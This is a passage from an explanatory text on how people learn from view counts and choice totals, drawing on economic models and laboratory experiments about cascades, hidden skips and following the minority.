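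The rule works because hints are usually right. When the share is 60 per cent, the next person watches with probability 0.66 if the item is good and 0.51 if it is bad, so the share tends to rise for good items and fall for bad ones. Arieli and colleagues prove that if everyone uses the rule, the probability of a right choice approaches 1 with any informative hints, and that no other way of turning beliefs into choices does this for every kind of hint. People don't need to know how reliable other people's hints are. But treating every earlier choice as independent fails, however people then turn their beliefs into choices.

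Someone who thinks an item is 78 per cent likely to be good should always watch it, but the rule makes them skip it 22 per cent of the time. Learning this way can also be very slow. In the view-count problem, an uninformed person who uses the rule watches with a probability equal to the current share of people who watched. With φ at 0.1, the expected share of people who skip a good lesson shrinks in proportion to the number of exposures raised to the power −0.1, so the audience has to grow about a thousandfold to halve it. Using the rule also requires knowing how many people skipped, because the share can't be calculated from views alone.

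### Where the informed viewers come from

So far, φ has been fixed. But knowing the quality usually takes effort, such as reading reviews or learning enough plumbing to judge a lesson. Let c be the effort required.

An informed person gets +1 from a good item and 0 from a bad one, or π on average before the cost. Let m be the rate at which an uninformed person misses good items and w the rate at which she watches bad ones. She gets π(1 − m) − (1 − π)w. The difference is:

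gain from knowing = πm + (1 − π)w

More people will pay to know the quality if the gain from knowing it exceeds c, and fewer will if the gain is less than c. In an equilibrium where some people pay and others don't, the gain must therefore equal c, which means that followers must still make some errors. With a prior probability of 0.4 that a lesson is good and a cost of 0.1, followers who never watch a bad lesson must miss a quarter of the good ones, and followers who never miss a good lesson must watch a sixth of the bad ones.

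The example of the hundred exposures shows how this balance arises. Suppose people must decide whether to pay for information, perhaps by subscribing to a review magazine, before they see a count, and nearly all of them will then see a count from a hundred earlier people. With 10 per cent informed and good and bad lessons equally likely, someone relying on the count missed 13 per cent of good lessons and watched 16 per cent of bad ones, so the gain from knowing the quality was about 0.145. With 20 per cent informed, both error rates would be about 2 per cent and the gain about 0.02. If the information cost 0.145, the informed share would therefore fall back from 20 to 10 per cent.

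A larger audience doesn't help the followers in this equilibrium. The strength of the evidence depends on φ√N, the informed share times the square root of the audience size, so a count from 400 people of whom 5 per cent are informed is about as reliable as one from 100 people of whom 10 per cent are. If the audience quadruples, the informed share halves, and followers are wrong as often as before.

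Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, found the same offsetting effect in financial markets. In their model, traders can pay to learn something about an asset's return or rely on its price, which reflects both what the informed traders know and random changes in supply. If supply becomes noisier, more traders pay for information, and the price ends up exactly as informative as before. Without any noise there is no equilibrium. If some traders paid for information, the price would reveal all of it, so they would have no reason to pay. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and someone would gain by paying.

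In their market, the gain from being informed falls as more traders become informed, both because the price reveals more and because fewer uninformed traders are left to profit from. Only the first reason applies to videos, because one person watching a lesson takes nothing from anyone else.

People who can see the record before deciding whether to pay may stop paying very early. Suppose the lesson has a prior probability of 0.4 of being good, finding out costs 0.1, and everyone, including those who have paid, mistakenly does the opposite of what they intend 5 per cent of the time. The first person pays. If she watches, the odds that the lesson is good rise by a factor of 19 to about 12.7 to 1. The chance that it is bad is then only 7 per cent, so finding out is no longer worth 0.1 to the second person or anyone after him. If she skips, the chance that it is good falls to about 3 per cent,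 and nobody after her pays either.

One lesson in twenty therefore ends up with the wrong herd, which never breaks because all the later skips are accidental. The outcome resembles that of the simple binary model, even though anyone who paid would know the quality for certain. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people are more inclined to copy when private information is costly, and this is an extreme case.

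### Paying to inspect

Sometimes people can learn the quality only by trying the product. Hendricks, Sorensen and Wiseman (2012), in *Observational Learning and Demand for Search Goods*, model customers who see how many people have bought a product and have a hint about whether they will like it. Each customer decides whether to pay to inspect the product, then buys it only if she likes what she finds. Low sales may mean that few people liked the product or that few inspected it.

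Bad products always end up ignored in this model. As long as customers keep inspecting, the proportion who buy eventually reveals that a product is bad, and then it isn't worth inspecting. Good products may also end up ignored. Suppose 40 per cent of people like a good product and 10 per cent like a bad one, the prior is even, and finding a product you like is worth 1. The best possible hint doubles a person's odds of liking the product. If inspecting costs 0.25, people stop inspecting once the odds are 6 to 1 that the product is bad. For a good product, the average of these odds must again stay at 1, so it ends up ignored one time in six. If inspecting costs 0.3, this rises to about one in three.

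The chance that people end up ignoring a good product depends on the strongest hint anyone can have about its quality, but not on how common strong hints are. Hendricks and colleagues conclude that reviews and word of mouth may change early sales without changing this chance.

Hendricks and colleagues tested the model on the MusicLab data, which suit it well because visitors had to listen to a song before they could download it. In each of the eight copies of the site that showed download counts, they measured how often the last 200 visitors listened to each song. As the model predicts, good songs tended to be either popular or nearly ignored. The best song, judged by downloads per listen among visitors who saw no counts, had listening rates of 18 to 30 per cent in five copies but 2.5 and 3.5 per cent in two others. They estimate that the chance of being ignored ranged from 50 per cent for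 the best song to 96 per cent for the worst.

The counts changed which songs people listened to, but did not make them more likely to download a song once they had heard it. This suggests that visitors used the counts to decide what to try and were not simply conforming. The evidence is weaker that low counts caused visitors to neglect unpopular songs, because those sites also listed songs in order of downloads, with unpopular songs at the bottom of the page. In a version of the experiment that showed counts but listed songs in random order, the estimated effects were in the same direction but much less precise.

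It matters that the customers see purchases. In an earlier version of the model, they saw how many people had inspected a product, and everyone could end up inspecting a bad one. The same could happen if people can buy without inspecting. A view of a free video is closer to an inspection than to a purchase, since people have to open the video to find out whether it is good. The number of people who finished or saved the video would be closer to a sales figure.

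## When views are counted but skips are not

In the last section, each person could see every earlier skip, and those skips eventually broke up a herd on a bad lesson. Real view counters leave skips out, and sales figures have the same gap. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that it is easy to find out how many people have bought a Tesla 3, but not how many considered one and decided against it. Leaving out skips does little harm when people are wrongly skipping a good item, but it can do a lot when they are wrongly watching a bad one.

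### Wrong skipping and wrong watching

Suppose again that one person in ten is informed and that nobody makes mistakes, but the platform now shows only the number of views. If the prior is 0.4, uninformed people skip when the count is zero, so the first view can only come from an informed person, as before. After that view, uninformed people stop skipping the good lesson. Hiding the skips therefore changes nothing.

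With a prior of 0.6, uninformed people watch when the count is zero. If they could see skips, the first skip would prove that the lesson was bad, and everyone would stop watching after about nine views. When the platform shows only views, the informed tenth of the audience still skips a bad lesson, but the uninformed can't see this and keep watching. The bad lesson's count then grows nine-tenths as fast as a good one's for as long as people keep coming.

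An uninformed viewer who understands all this still can't correct for it. Suppose the audience is large and she doesn't know how many people came before her. If the lesson is good, exactly one person sees each count, because that person watches and raises it by one. If the lesson is bad, an average of 1.11 people see each count, because one person in ten skips and leaves it unchanged. A count of 500 is therefore slightly more probable if the lesson is bad, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 for good against bad. Her odds that the lesson is good fall from 3:2 to 1.35:1, so she still watches. A count of 5,000 would give the same ratio, as long as the full audience is much larger than that.

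The rule that a single view proves quality also depends on nobody making mistakes. If uninformed people make mistakes 5 per cent of the time, as in the last section, about 99 out of 100 bad lessons have at least one view after a hundred exposures. A single view then doesn't prove quality to someone who can't tell whether the lesson was shown to two people or two hundred.

### People who don't know their place in line

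Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011), in *Aggregate information cascades*, study the same kind of counter when everyone has a weak hint about quality, as in the simple binary model. People choose in a random order. Each person sees only how many earlier people took the visible action, such as watching, and doesn't know her own place in the order. In equilibrium, a cascade can form on watching but never on skipping.

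To see why, suppose there were a cascade on skipping, so that people who see a count of zero skip whatever their hints.

1. The first person sees zero and skips.
2. The second person therefore also sees zero and skips, and so does everyone after her.
3. The count is then zero at every place in line, for good and bad items alike, so seeing a zero has a likelihood ratio of 1.
4. A person with a favourable hint, right 70 per cent of the time, is left with odds of 7 to 3 in the item's favour. She should watch, which contradicts the assumption that everyone skips.

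If people followed this habit, the only evidence that could justify it would disappear. A higher count is never a worse sign of quality than a lower one, so a person with a favourable hint should watch at every other count too.

A habit of watching items whose view counts have reached some threshold doesn't undermine itself in this way. Below the threshold, people act on their hints, so good items reach it more often than bad ones.

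A count of zero is still mild evidence that the item is bad. In a line of three people who follow their hints, an average of 1.39 people see a zero if the item is good (the first person for certain, the second with probability 0.3 and the third with probability 0.09) and 2.19 if it is bad. Before seeing the count, each person is equally likely to be at any place in line, so the likelihood ratio is 1.39/2.19, or about 0.63. A favourable hint outweighs this and makes the odds 1.48 to 1 that the item is good. In a very long line the two averages rise to 1.43 and 3.33, a ratio of 3/7. This equals the strength of one unfavourable hint, so in a finite line a count of zero never fully cancels a favourable hint.

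*Social learning with partial and aggregate information* (Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, 2024) proves a stronger result, that at a count of zero a person should follow her own hint whatever everyone else does. A count of zero is the strongest evidence against the item when everyone follows their hints, because any favourable hint would then have produced a view. If some people wrongly ignore favourable hints, a count of zero is weaker evidence against the item, and the case for following a favourable hint gets stronger. At the other extreme, if everyone did the opposite of what their hints suggested, a count of zero would be evidence in the item's favour, but too weak to outweigh an unfavourable hint.

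### When people know the time

The argument changes if people know how long the item has been available. In *Biased social learning*, Herrera and Hörner (2013) study people who come across an opportunity at random times, at an average rate that everyone knows. Each person sees when earlier people took it, but not whether or when anyone declined. One of their examples is an empty taxi queue, which could mean that taxis come often or that the spot is not a taxi rank.

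While nobody watches, the probability that the item is good falls steadily, because it becomes more likely that people have come across it and chosen not to watch. Each view makes the probability jump up. In one of their examples, the item is equally likely to be good or bad at first, and the strongest possible hint multiplies or divides the odds that it is good by about 2.7. If one person a day comes across the item on average, the probability that it is good falls to 30 per cent after five days without a view. A view at that point raises it to 52 per cent. The same view at the start would have been weaker evidence, because a modestly favourable hint was enough to make someone watch then, whereas by day five it takes a strong one.

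If an item gets no views, the probability that it is good falls towards 27 per cent, and people become less and less likely to watch it. At 27 per cent, even the strongest favourable hint would only raise the probability to 50 per cent. In this example, 14 per cent of good items and 39 per cent of bad ones never get a view.

So people can get stuck on skipping as well as on watching, provided hints have limited strength. The contradiction in the previous model doesn't arise here, because people can treat an early view count of zero differently from a late one. The first arrivals know they are early and follow their hints, so a count that is still zero later is evidence against the item, and late arrivals can reasonably give up on it.

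Hiding refusals doesn't necessarily make this worse. If everyone in the example could see refusals, larger shares of both good and bad items would never be watched, about 16 per cent and 44 per cent respectively. Herrera and Hörner find that in cases like this one, if all that counts is whether anyone ever watches an item, the harm from the extra bad items watched when refusals are hidden outweighs the benefit from the extra good ones. With some other distributions of hints, the benefit outweighs the harm.

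They also prove that the crowd always learns the truth eventually if hints can be arbitrarily strong. This result depends on everyone knowing the arrival rate, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a low view count came from few visitors or from many skips.

Informed viewers are the extreme case of strong hints, so uninformed people who know how much time has passed also eventually stop watching a bad lesson. If one person in ten is informed, the prior that the lesson is good is 0.6, and an average of 100 people a week come across it, a good lesson should get 100 views a week and a bad one 90. For a bad lesson, the odds that it is good fall from 3:2 to even after about 78 exposures on average, or five to six days, and uninformed people stop watching. When skips are visible, this takes only ten exposures. If a good lesson falls below even odds through bad luck, the next view shows that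 it is good, because only informed people would still be watching.

### An experiment with groups of 3, 10 and 19

Cavatorta and colleagues tested the version without a clock on 195 people, mostly undergraduates at University College London. In each round, a computer chose a good or a bad project with equal probability. Each participant received a private hint that was right 70 per cent of the time. She also saw how many people before her had predicted that the project was good (called "investing" in the paper), but not how many had predicted that it was bad. The computer picked three rounds at random for payment, and each correct prediction in those rounds earned £7.

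If participants had chosen one after another, they could have guessed their places in line from how long they waited. Each person therefore filled in a table before the round, choosing what to do for every possible count with each hint. The computer then drew the order and the hints and applied the choices. The experimenters could also tell whether someone would ignore her hint, because her table included her choices for both hints.

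In theory, people with favourable hints should always invest, and people with unfavourable hints should invest only once the count reaches 2 in a group of three, 4 in a group of ten and 7 in a group of nineteen. For a group of ten, the table gives the odds that the project is good if everyone follows the theory, and the share of participants who actually invested.

| Count | Odds with an unfavourable hint | Invested | Odds with a favourable hint | Invested |
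|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 15% | 1.03 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 15% | 1.18 | 46% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 18% | 1.62 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.52 | 33% | 2.82 | 78% |
| 4 | 1.55 | 53% | 8.41 | 89% |
| 5 | 2.08 | 71% | 11.3 | 92% |
| 9 | 12.7 | 88% | 69.2 | 97% |

For someone with an unfavourable hint, the odds that the project is good jump from below 1 at a count of 3 to above 1 at a count of 4. Below 4, people follow their hints, so a bad project's count rises slowly and several people may see the same number. In a line of ten, an average of 1.41 people see a count of 3 if the project is good, and 1.17 if it is bad. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.21, and multiplying it by 3/7 for the unfavourable hint gives odds of 0.52.

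Everyone who sees a count of 4 invests, so exactly one person sees that count for each project that reaches it. The odds that such a project is good therefore depend only on the prior odds and on how often good and bad projects get four investments from the first nine people. About 97 per cent of good projects do, against 27 per cent of bad ones, a ratio of 3.6. Multiplying by the prior odds of 3/7 gives odds of 1.55.

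The odds continue to rise after this, even though everyone now ignores their own hint. Someone who sees a count of 5 knows that the first four investments came from the first eight people, which is even less likely for a bad project. A count of 9 means that the first four people all had favourable hints, which happens 24 per cent of the time for good projects and 0.8 per cent for bad ones. The odds rise because a person doesn't know how many people it took to reach the threshold, and each further investment makes it more likely that it took only a few. In the simple binary model, by contrast, Dan learns nothing from Carol's view because he already knows her place in line.

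In theory, the threshold also limits how often the crowd can go wrong. For the odds that a project is good to be above 1 at the threshold, good projects must reach it more than 7/3 times as often as bad ones. Even if every good project reaches it, fewer than three in seven bad projects can, however many people are in line.

### What participants did

The groups of three behaved roughly as the theory predicted. At a count of zero, 71 per cent of people with a favourable hint invested, and at a count of 2, 86 per cent of those with an unfavourable hint invested. The larger groups deviated from the theory in both directions.

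When the count was zero, participants chose to refuse regardless of their hint 51 per cent of the time in groups of ten and 54 per cent of the time in groups of nineteen, although theory predicts that nobody would. Once the count had reached the threshold, theory predicts that everyone would invest regardless of their hint, but only 64 per cent did so in groups of ten.

| Group size | Predicted threshold | Invested whatever the hint, at or above the threshold | All investment: theory | All investment: laboratory | Correct choices: theory | Correct choices: laboratory |
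|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 82% | 54% | 47% | 72% | 66% |
| 10 | 4 | 64% | 59% | 40% | 74% | 61% |
| 19 | 7 | 51% | 59% | 37% | 75% | 63% |

A participant who ignored the count and followed her hint would have been right 70 per cent of the time. Participants did worse than that in all three group sizes, so on average the count made their decisions worse.

Refusing at zero was a bigger mistake than the theory implies. In a group of ten whose members all follow their hints, a person with a favourable hint and an empty count has odds of only 1.03 to 1 that investing is right, and investing is worth about 10p more than refusing. But the other members were refusing too often, so an empty count was weaker evidence against investing. Cavatorta and colleagues recalculated the odds from what people actually did and got 1.63 to 1. Investing would have been right 62 per cent of the time,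 and refusing gave up an average of about £1.70.

Participants couldn't see those odds, though. Someone who assumed that the others were following their hints would have thought the odds were almost even, and 46 per cent is close to half. The other results for groups of ten fit this explanation surprisingly well. In all twenty combinations of count and hint, the share who invested was within about eight percentage points of the theoretical probability that the project was good. That is close to the rule Arieli and colleagues studied, in which people act with a probability equal to their belief. The match is looser in groups of nineteen, where the gap reaches 17 points, and groups of three came closer to always making the better choice.

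Cavatorta and colleagues favour a different explanation, that people gave the wrong weight to their own hints. They fitted a model in which people make a mistake less often when they lose more by it, and may overweight or underweight their hints. By their estimates, participants in groups of ten treated a favourable hint as if it raised the odds in the project's favour by a factor of only 1.2, when the correct factor was 2.33. In groups of nineteen, people underweighted favourable hints to a similar degree and overweighted unfavourable ones, treating them as if they raised the odds against the project by a factor of nearly 5. These estimates assume that participants understood how the others were behaving. If they didn't, some of the apparent underweighting of favourable hints may instead be a mistaken belief that a count of zero was worse news than it was.

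Earlier cascade experiments had generally found that people rely too much on their own hints. But in the standard design nobody can follow the crowd too much, because ignoring a hint is correct once one choice leads by two and does no harm when it leads by one. With a counter that leaves out refusals, researchers can observe both too much reliance on hints and too much following of the crowd.

### New items with low counts

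Reluctance to invest at low counts reduced investment most in good projects. In groups of nineteen, people chose to invest in good projects 49 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent in theory. If everyone had followed their own hint, the rate would have been 70 per cent. For bad projects, people invested 24 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent in theory. Each refusal also leaves the count low for the next person, which reinforces the reluctance.

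If viewers treat new videos the same way, a good one may stay unpopular because it started with no views. Someone with another reason to think a lesson is good, such as a friend's recommendation, should usually give a low count less weight than these participants did, especially if the lesson is new. An hour without views is almost no evidence against a lesson. A year without views is strong evidence if people have regularly come across the lesson, but weak evidence if hardly anyone has.

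The results also bear on whether to publish counts. In *When half the truth is better than the truth*, an earlier version of their model, Guarino, Huck and Harmgart (2008) suggested that a central agency, for example in the health sector, might do best to withhold information from the public. If doctors can see how many colleagues have adopted a new treatment but not how many rejected it, theory predicts a bias towards adoption, so an agency worried that the treatment is useless or expensive might hide the number. In the laboratory, however, showing the number pushed adoption well below half in large groups, so Cavatorta and colleagues advise caution about such policies.

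The comparison with online viewing is weak because everyone in the experiment had some evidence and nobody was certain. An uninformed viewer online has no favourable hint to follow, so with a prior of 0.4 she is right to skip when the count is zero, and she relies on informed viewers to raise the count if the lesson is good. The laboratory result therefore applies best to viewers who know a little about the plumber or have watched one of his other lessons.

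Participants also knew the size of their group, which made it possible to calculate the thresholds. Four investments from at most nine people are good evidence, but four views of a video are much harder to interpret when it may have appeared on nine screens or nine thousand, as the earlier examples with unknown audiences showed.

In the experiment, refusing a project counted as a prediction and earned £7 if the project was bad. Someone who scrolls past a bad video earns nothing and may hardly notice making a choice. Participants also chose for every possible count at once, so they saw a count of zero in a table next to counts of 9 or 18, which may have made it look worse than it would alone. They couldn't try a project before deciding, whereas a viewer can open a video, watch for twenty seconds and leave. The counter may still record a view, so some people who rejected the video may be counted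 as having chosen it.

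## When the less popular option is the better guess

A video's view count doesn't record the people who skip it, but if they watch a rival video instead, their choice adds to the rival's count. Suppose the woman with the leak finds two lessons, A and B, that give opposite instructions for the same tap, so exactly one is good. Everyone with this problem watches one of the two. The platform shows both counts but not the order of the views. Ann, Bob and Carol have already chosen, one after another, and the woman sees two views for A and one for B.

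Callander and Hörner (2009) showed in *The wisdom of the minority* that choosing the less popular option can be rational if few people are well informed. A tourist choosing between two restaurants has the same problem as someone comparing view counts, because he can count the diners in each but can't tell who sat down first.

### Two views against one

Suppose each person has probability φ of knowing which of lessons A and B is good, and otherwise thinks the two are equally likely to be good. Informed people always watch the good lesson. If Ann, Bob and Carol are uninformed, they always watch whichever lesson has more views, and toss a coin if the counts are equal.

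So if the count is two to one, Ann must have been uninformed and chosen the bad lesson. If she had chosen the good one, Bob and Carol would have watched it too, either because they knew it was good or because it was ahead, and the count would be three to nil. The views could have come in three orders.

- **AAB.** Carol went against a lead of two to nil. An uninformed person would have followed it, so Carol knew that B was good. Ann's coin fell on A, with probability (1 − φ)/2, Bob was uninformed, with probability 1 − φ, and Carol was informed, with probability φ.
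- **ABA.** Bob went against Ann, so he knew that B was good. Carol then faced a tie, and she watched the bad lesson because she was uninformed and her coin fell on A, with probability (1 − φ)/2.
- **BAA.** Bob again went against Ann, but this time he knew that A was good. Carol faced a tie and watched A, either because she was informed or because her coin fell that way. The probability of that is φ + (1 − φ)/2, or (1 + φ)/2.

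Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of each order if the lesson in the second column is the good one. Each order is impossible if the other lesson is good.

| Order | Good lesson | Probability | With φ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAB | B | φ(1 − φ)²/2 | 4.05% |
| ABA | B | φ(1 − φ)²/4 | 2.03% |
| BAA | A | φ(1 − φ)(1 + φ)/4 | 2.48% |

The first two rows add up to 3φ(1 − φ)²/4. Dividing by the third row gives

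odds that B is good = 3(1 − φ) to (1 + φ)

When φ is 0.1, the odds that B is good are 2.7 to 1.1, or about 71 per cent. The odds fall to 2 to 1 when φ is 0.2 and are even when φ is 0.5. Above 0.5, the woman should follow the majority. Brunner (2010), in *Information Aggregation and Allocative Efficiency in Complex Environments*, works through the same cases but prints a formula that gives 63 per cent for φ = 0.1. His cases lead to the formula above, and both formulas give one half at φ = 0.5.

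B does better because each of the three orders contains exactly one person who went against a visible lead, and only an informed person does that here. The woman therefore has to work out which lesson this dissenter watched. If the dissenter was Carol, she is the only viewer of her lesson. If it was Bob, Carol chose the same lesson as him only slightly more often than not, because she saw a tie and probably didn't know which lesson was better. So the dissenter is more often B's only viewer than one of A's two.

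A split count is also stronger evidence than a unanimous one. With φ at 0.1, a lesson that leads by three to nil is good only 60 per cent of the time, because two of its three views may be copies. But the first three people split less than 9 per cent of the time, and over all possible counts the lesson that is ahead after three views is good 57 per cent of the time. The less popular lesson can therefore be the better guess after a split even if, as *Market Share Indicates Quality* claims, the product with the larger share is generally more likely to be the better one.

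### Longer leads

One might expect the case for B to weaken as A pulls further ahead, but it gets stronger. Suppose the woman makes her choice, and a fifth person, Dan, sees three views for A and one for B. If she was uninformed and saw two to one, she watched B, by the reasoning above. So A can have reached three to one from two to one only if she knew that A was good. The other possibility is that the first three people all watched A and she went against them because she knew that B was good. The odds that B is good are now

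2(1 − φ)² to φ(1 + φ)

With φ at 0.1, the odds that the less popular option is better are about 15 to 1. When views are split four to one, they are above 130 to 1. Brunner explains that when the lead is four to one or more, the leading option being better requires nearly everyone who chose it to have been informed, while the option with a single view being better requires only the last viewer to have been.

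These steep odds depend on each person trusting the others to reason this way. If the woman had just followed the majority, Dan's odds at a count of three to one would still favour B, but only by 3.7 to 1.

### What earlier viewers could see

If the woman alone could see the order of the three views, she would follow the dissenter and always be right. If everyone can see it, an uninformed person should simply follow whoever chose last, because that person either knew the answer or was following the best evidence available. For example, Carol would know that Bob's choice of B after Ann's A came from an informed person, and she would copy it, so the order ABA would never occur.

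The woman should favour the less popular lesson only if the people before her saw the totals and copied the leader without knowing the order. Suppose instead that Ann, Bob and Carol could see the order, but she sees only that A leads B two to one. The only possible orders are AAB and BAA, and the odds that B is good are (1 − φ) to 1, so A is a slightly better guess. The more popular lesson is also the better guess when nobody could see any counts and each person chose independently, as in the earlier comparison of lessons with 37 and 27 views.

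### How many well-informed people is too many

According to Callander and Hörner, the less popular option can be the better guess when people differ in how much they know and see only how many others chose each option, as when customers see market shares. The differences in knowledge must be large enough, and the well informed must be few enough. Callander and Hörner add that a lone dissenter can be right even if most people are well informed.

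In the example, the less popular option cannot be the better guess once more than half of people are informed. But informed people in the example are certain, and everyone else knows nothing. It is easier to see how the less popular option could be the better guess if people can be well informed without being certain. Suppose one person in ten is certain which lesson is good and everyone else has a hint that is right 80 per cent of the time. Ann's choice is right 82 per cent of the time, so Bob should copy her even if his own hint disagrees. Anyone else who has only a hint should also copy a unanimous record, so only someone who is certain will break it.

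When one option leads by two views to one, the odds are 1.3 to 1 that the option with one view is better. These odds are too weak to outweigh a person's own hint, so after a split people follow their hints for a while. The odds rise as the lead grows. At fourteen views to one they reach 4.2 to 1, just enough to outweigh an 80 per cent reliable hint in favour of the leader, so a person with such a hint should choose the option with one view.

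If the leader is good, Ann was wrong, Bob corrected her, and the next thirteen people all chose the leader while relying mostly on their own hints. Once Bob has corrected her, the chance that all thirteen choose the leader is about 8 per cent. If the lone view is right, the most likely explanation is that thirteen uncertain people copied Ann before someone certain arrived. The chance of thirteen uncertain people in a row is about 25 per cent.

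### What people did in the laboratory

Brunner and Goeree (2009) tested the theory with students at the California Institute of Technology in *Wise crowds or wise minorities?* One of two options was correct, and each participant had a small chance of learning which. In half the sessions, participants saw the full sequence of earlier choices, and in the other half they saw only the total for each option.

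The experimenters ran ten sessions of each kind, with ten rounds per session. In five of the ten, each person had a 10 per cent chance of being informed and the group had 11 to 13 members. In the other five, the chance was 20 per cent and the group had seven. The experimenters chose group sizes of 13 and seven because these were the largest at which following the minority was optimal after every possible split. They drew the order of play from an urn and brought the information to each person's seat in turn. A correct choice earned $4, and everyone learned the answer at the end of each round.

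Informed participants always chose correctly. The table shows what the uninformed did.

| What the uninformed person saw | Best choice in theory | How often people made it |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier choices the same (both versions) | follow them | 87% |
| Full order, with one person breaking a unanimous run | follow that person | 72% |
| Totals only, with a split | follow the minority | 28% |

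People mostly followed the latest dissenter when they could see the order of choices, but mostly followed the majority when they could see only totals. In nine of the ten sessions with totals, they followed the majority more often than the minority. They were also less inclined to go against the majority as its lead grew, although in theory a bigger lead makes the minority a better guess.

The totals influenced people even when they could see the order of the choices. They followed the dissenter 80 per cent of the time if his option was by then in the majority, but only 58 per cent of the time if it was still in the minority. Following the last choice is at least an easy rule. Mann (2021), writing about groups of animals, points out that real animals probably can't calculate the right response to every possible sequence and may use simpler rules, such as responding to the totals.

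Participants chose correctly more often when they saw the full sequence (69 per cent) than when they saw only totals (62 per cent). If the uninformed participants had guessed at random, the figure would have been 58 per cent, and the improvement from seeing totals is too small to rule out chance. If everyone had reasoned perfectly, the figures would have been 78 per cent with the sequence and 72 per cent with totals.

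### Why following the majority paid

Participants who followed the majority were not making a mistake, given how others actually behaved. Brunner calculates that siding with the majority earned 36 cents more per choice on average than siding with the minority. Each choice had $4 at stake, so the majority was right about 54 or 55 per cent of the time.

The theory fails here because it assumes that only informed people choose against a lead. An uninformed person who does so by mistake looks the same. In the example with two lessons, suppose φ is 0.1 and uninformed people who mean to follow a lead sometimes watch the other lesson by mistake. If the woman sees two views for A and one for B, the chance that B is good is then as follows.

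| How often the uninformed go against a lead by mistake | Chance that B is good |
|---|---|
| never | 71% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 20% | 48% |

B's advantage disappears at an error rate of about 14 per cent. Most people are uninformed, so even a modest error rate produces as many accidental dissenters as informed ones. With a 10 per cent error rate, Carol chooses B despite A's two-to-nil lead 19 per cent of the time if A is bad and 9 per cent if it is good. Her choice is still evidence for B, just as one view is evidence for a single lesson when people sometimes choose by mistake, but it no longer proves that A is bad.

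Participants made more mistakes than this at the start of a round. According to the curve Brunner fitted to their choices, uninformed people went against a single predecessor about 21 per cent of the time and against two agreeing predecessors about 17 per cent of the time. At those rates, the majority in a two-to-one split is right 51 per cent of the time when φ is 0.1 and 54 per cent when it is 0.2. These mistakes were probably common because they cost little. When φ is 0.1, the first person's choice is right only 55 per cent of the time, so ignoring it costs an average of 40 cents.

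Brunner and Goeree compare several explanations of why people behaved as they did. In one, called *quantal response equilibrium*, everyone makes mistakes, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, and everyone allows for the mistakes of others. In another, the *level-k* model, people differ in how many steps ahead they reason:

- Level 0 chooses at random if uninformed.
- Level 1 assumes that everyone else is at level 0. The only systematic influence on the totals is then the informed people, so level 1 follows the majority.
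- Level 2 assumes that everyone else is at level 1, concludes that only informed people go against a lead, and follows the minority.

A person needs two steps of reasoning to see why the minority might be right, and must also consider other people's mistakes to see why it might not be. A level-1 participant and a very careful one may therefore both follow the majority, and it is impossible to tell them apart from a single choice.

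Brunner scores each model on a scale where 0 per cent is no better than assuming people choose by coin toss and 100 per cent is the best possible fit to the average behaviour in each situation. Over both versions of the experiment, the pure level-k model scores 58 per cent and quantal response equilibrium 86 per cent. The level-k model does badly because it doesn't allow for occasional mistakes, so one stray choice in ten rounds classes a person as level 0. Models that combine mistakes with different depths of reasoning fit best, at about 93 per cent. One of these is *noisy introspection*, a model by Goeree and Holt in which people at each level make mistakes and know that people at lower levels do too.

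If people at each level make mistakes but assume that others don't, the score falls to about 84 per cent, which suggests participants had some sense that others were unreliable. But for the sessions with totals alone, quantal response equilibrium scores 89 per cent and noisy introspection 92, so mistakes explain most of the majority-following there, and different depths of reasoning add a little.

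### Why this doesn't apply to a single count

A single view count can't show which option is less popular. In the example, a person who knows that A is bad watches B instead, and the view she adds to B makes her rejection of A visible. If there were only one lesson and one counter, she would leave and the counter would not record her rejection. For the same reason, the theory made no such prediction for the experiment by Cavatorta and colleagues, in which only one of the two actions was visible.

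The same inference works with one item, but only if people can see both decisions. Suppose a platform showed how many people had skipped a lesson as well as how many had watched it, and the prior was even. Two skips and one view would then be the same problem as two views for A and one for B. With φ at 0.1 and no mistakes, the lesson would be good 71 per cent of the time. If the platform hides the skips, the woman sees one view and can't tell whether that viewer went against a lead.

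She also shouldn't pick the less popular of two real videos for this reason alone. Everyone in the example comes across both lessons and watches exactly one, so the two counts add up to the number of people who have chosen. Online, one video may have 900 views and another 90,000 because the site showed the first to a hundredth as many people. Some people watch both, many watch neither, and both lessons may be good.

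## The game in which viewers wait for a high enough count

The woman with the leak can't tell from the view count alone how many people decided not to watch the lesson, but she can wait until the count is high before watching. If everyone else does the same, the count may never get that high. Altman and colleagues modelled this as a game to find out which minimum counts a viewer would still choose when everyone else chooses the same one.

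The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already described people who adopt a new behaviour once enough others have, but he treated each person's threshold as given. Altman and colleagues asked whether rational people would choose thresholds for themselves. They took from the queueing models the idea that uninformed people judge quality by a crowd.

### Push viewers and pull viewers

Each item in the model has a lifetime, τ, after which nobody is interested in it, perhaps weeks or months for a video and a few days for news. *Push viewers* watch because the promoter brought the item to them, for example through an advertisement or a post on a social network. *Pull viewers* find the item themselves, often by searching, and judge it by its view count. Only pull viewers choose strategically.

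Altman and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a video of President Obama singing "Sweet Home Chicago", which had more than 675,000 views. Its views grew quickly at first, as it spread to new sites such as Google Plus, and then at a steady rate that they attribute to pull viewers. Views of a recipe video for Sacher cake grew at a nearly constant rate throughout.

In the simplest version, push viewers arrive at a constant rate, which is at least as high for good items as for bad ones. For example, a plumbing lesson with a prior of 0.6 and a lifetime of ten days might gain 100 push views a day if it is good and 25 if it is bad. Push views alone would bring a good lesson to 1,000 views and a bad one to 250.

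The model doesn't include an informed share, but the two push rates imply one. If the plumber's promotion reaches the same number of people whether the lesson is good or bad, the extra 75 views a day must come from people who know the lesson is good. Informed viewers then account for three-quarters of a good lesson's push views. This doesn't determine φ, since 75 people could be 60 per cent of an audience of 125 a day or 10 per cent of an audience of 750.

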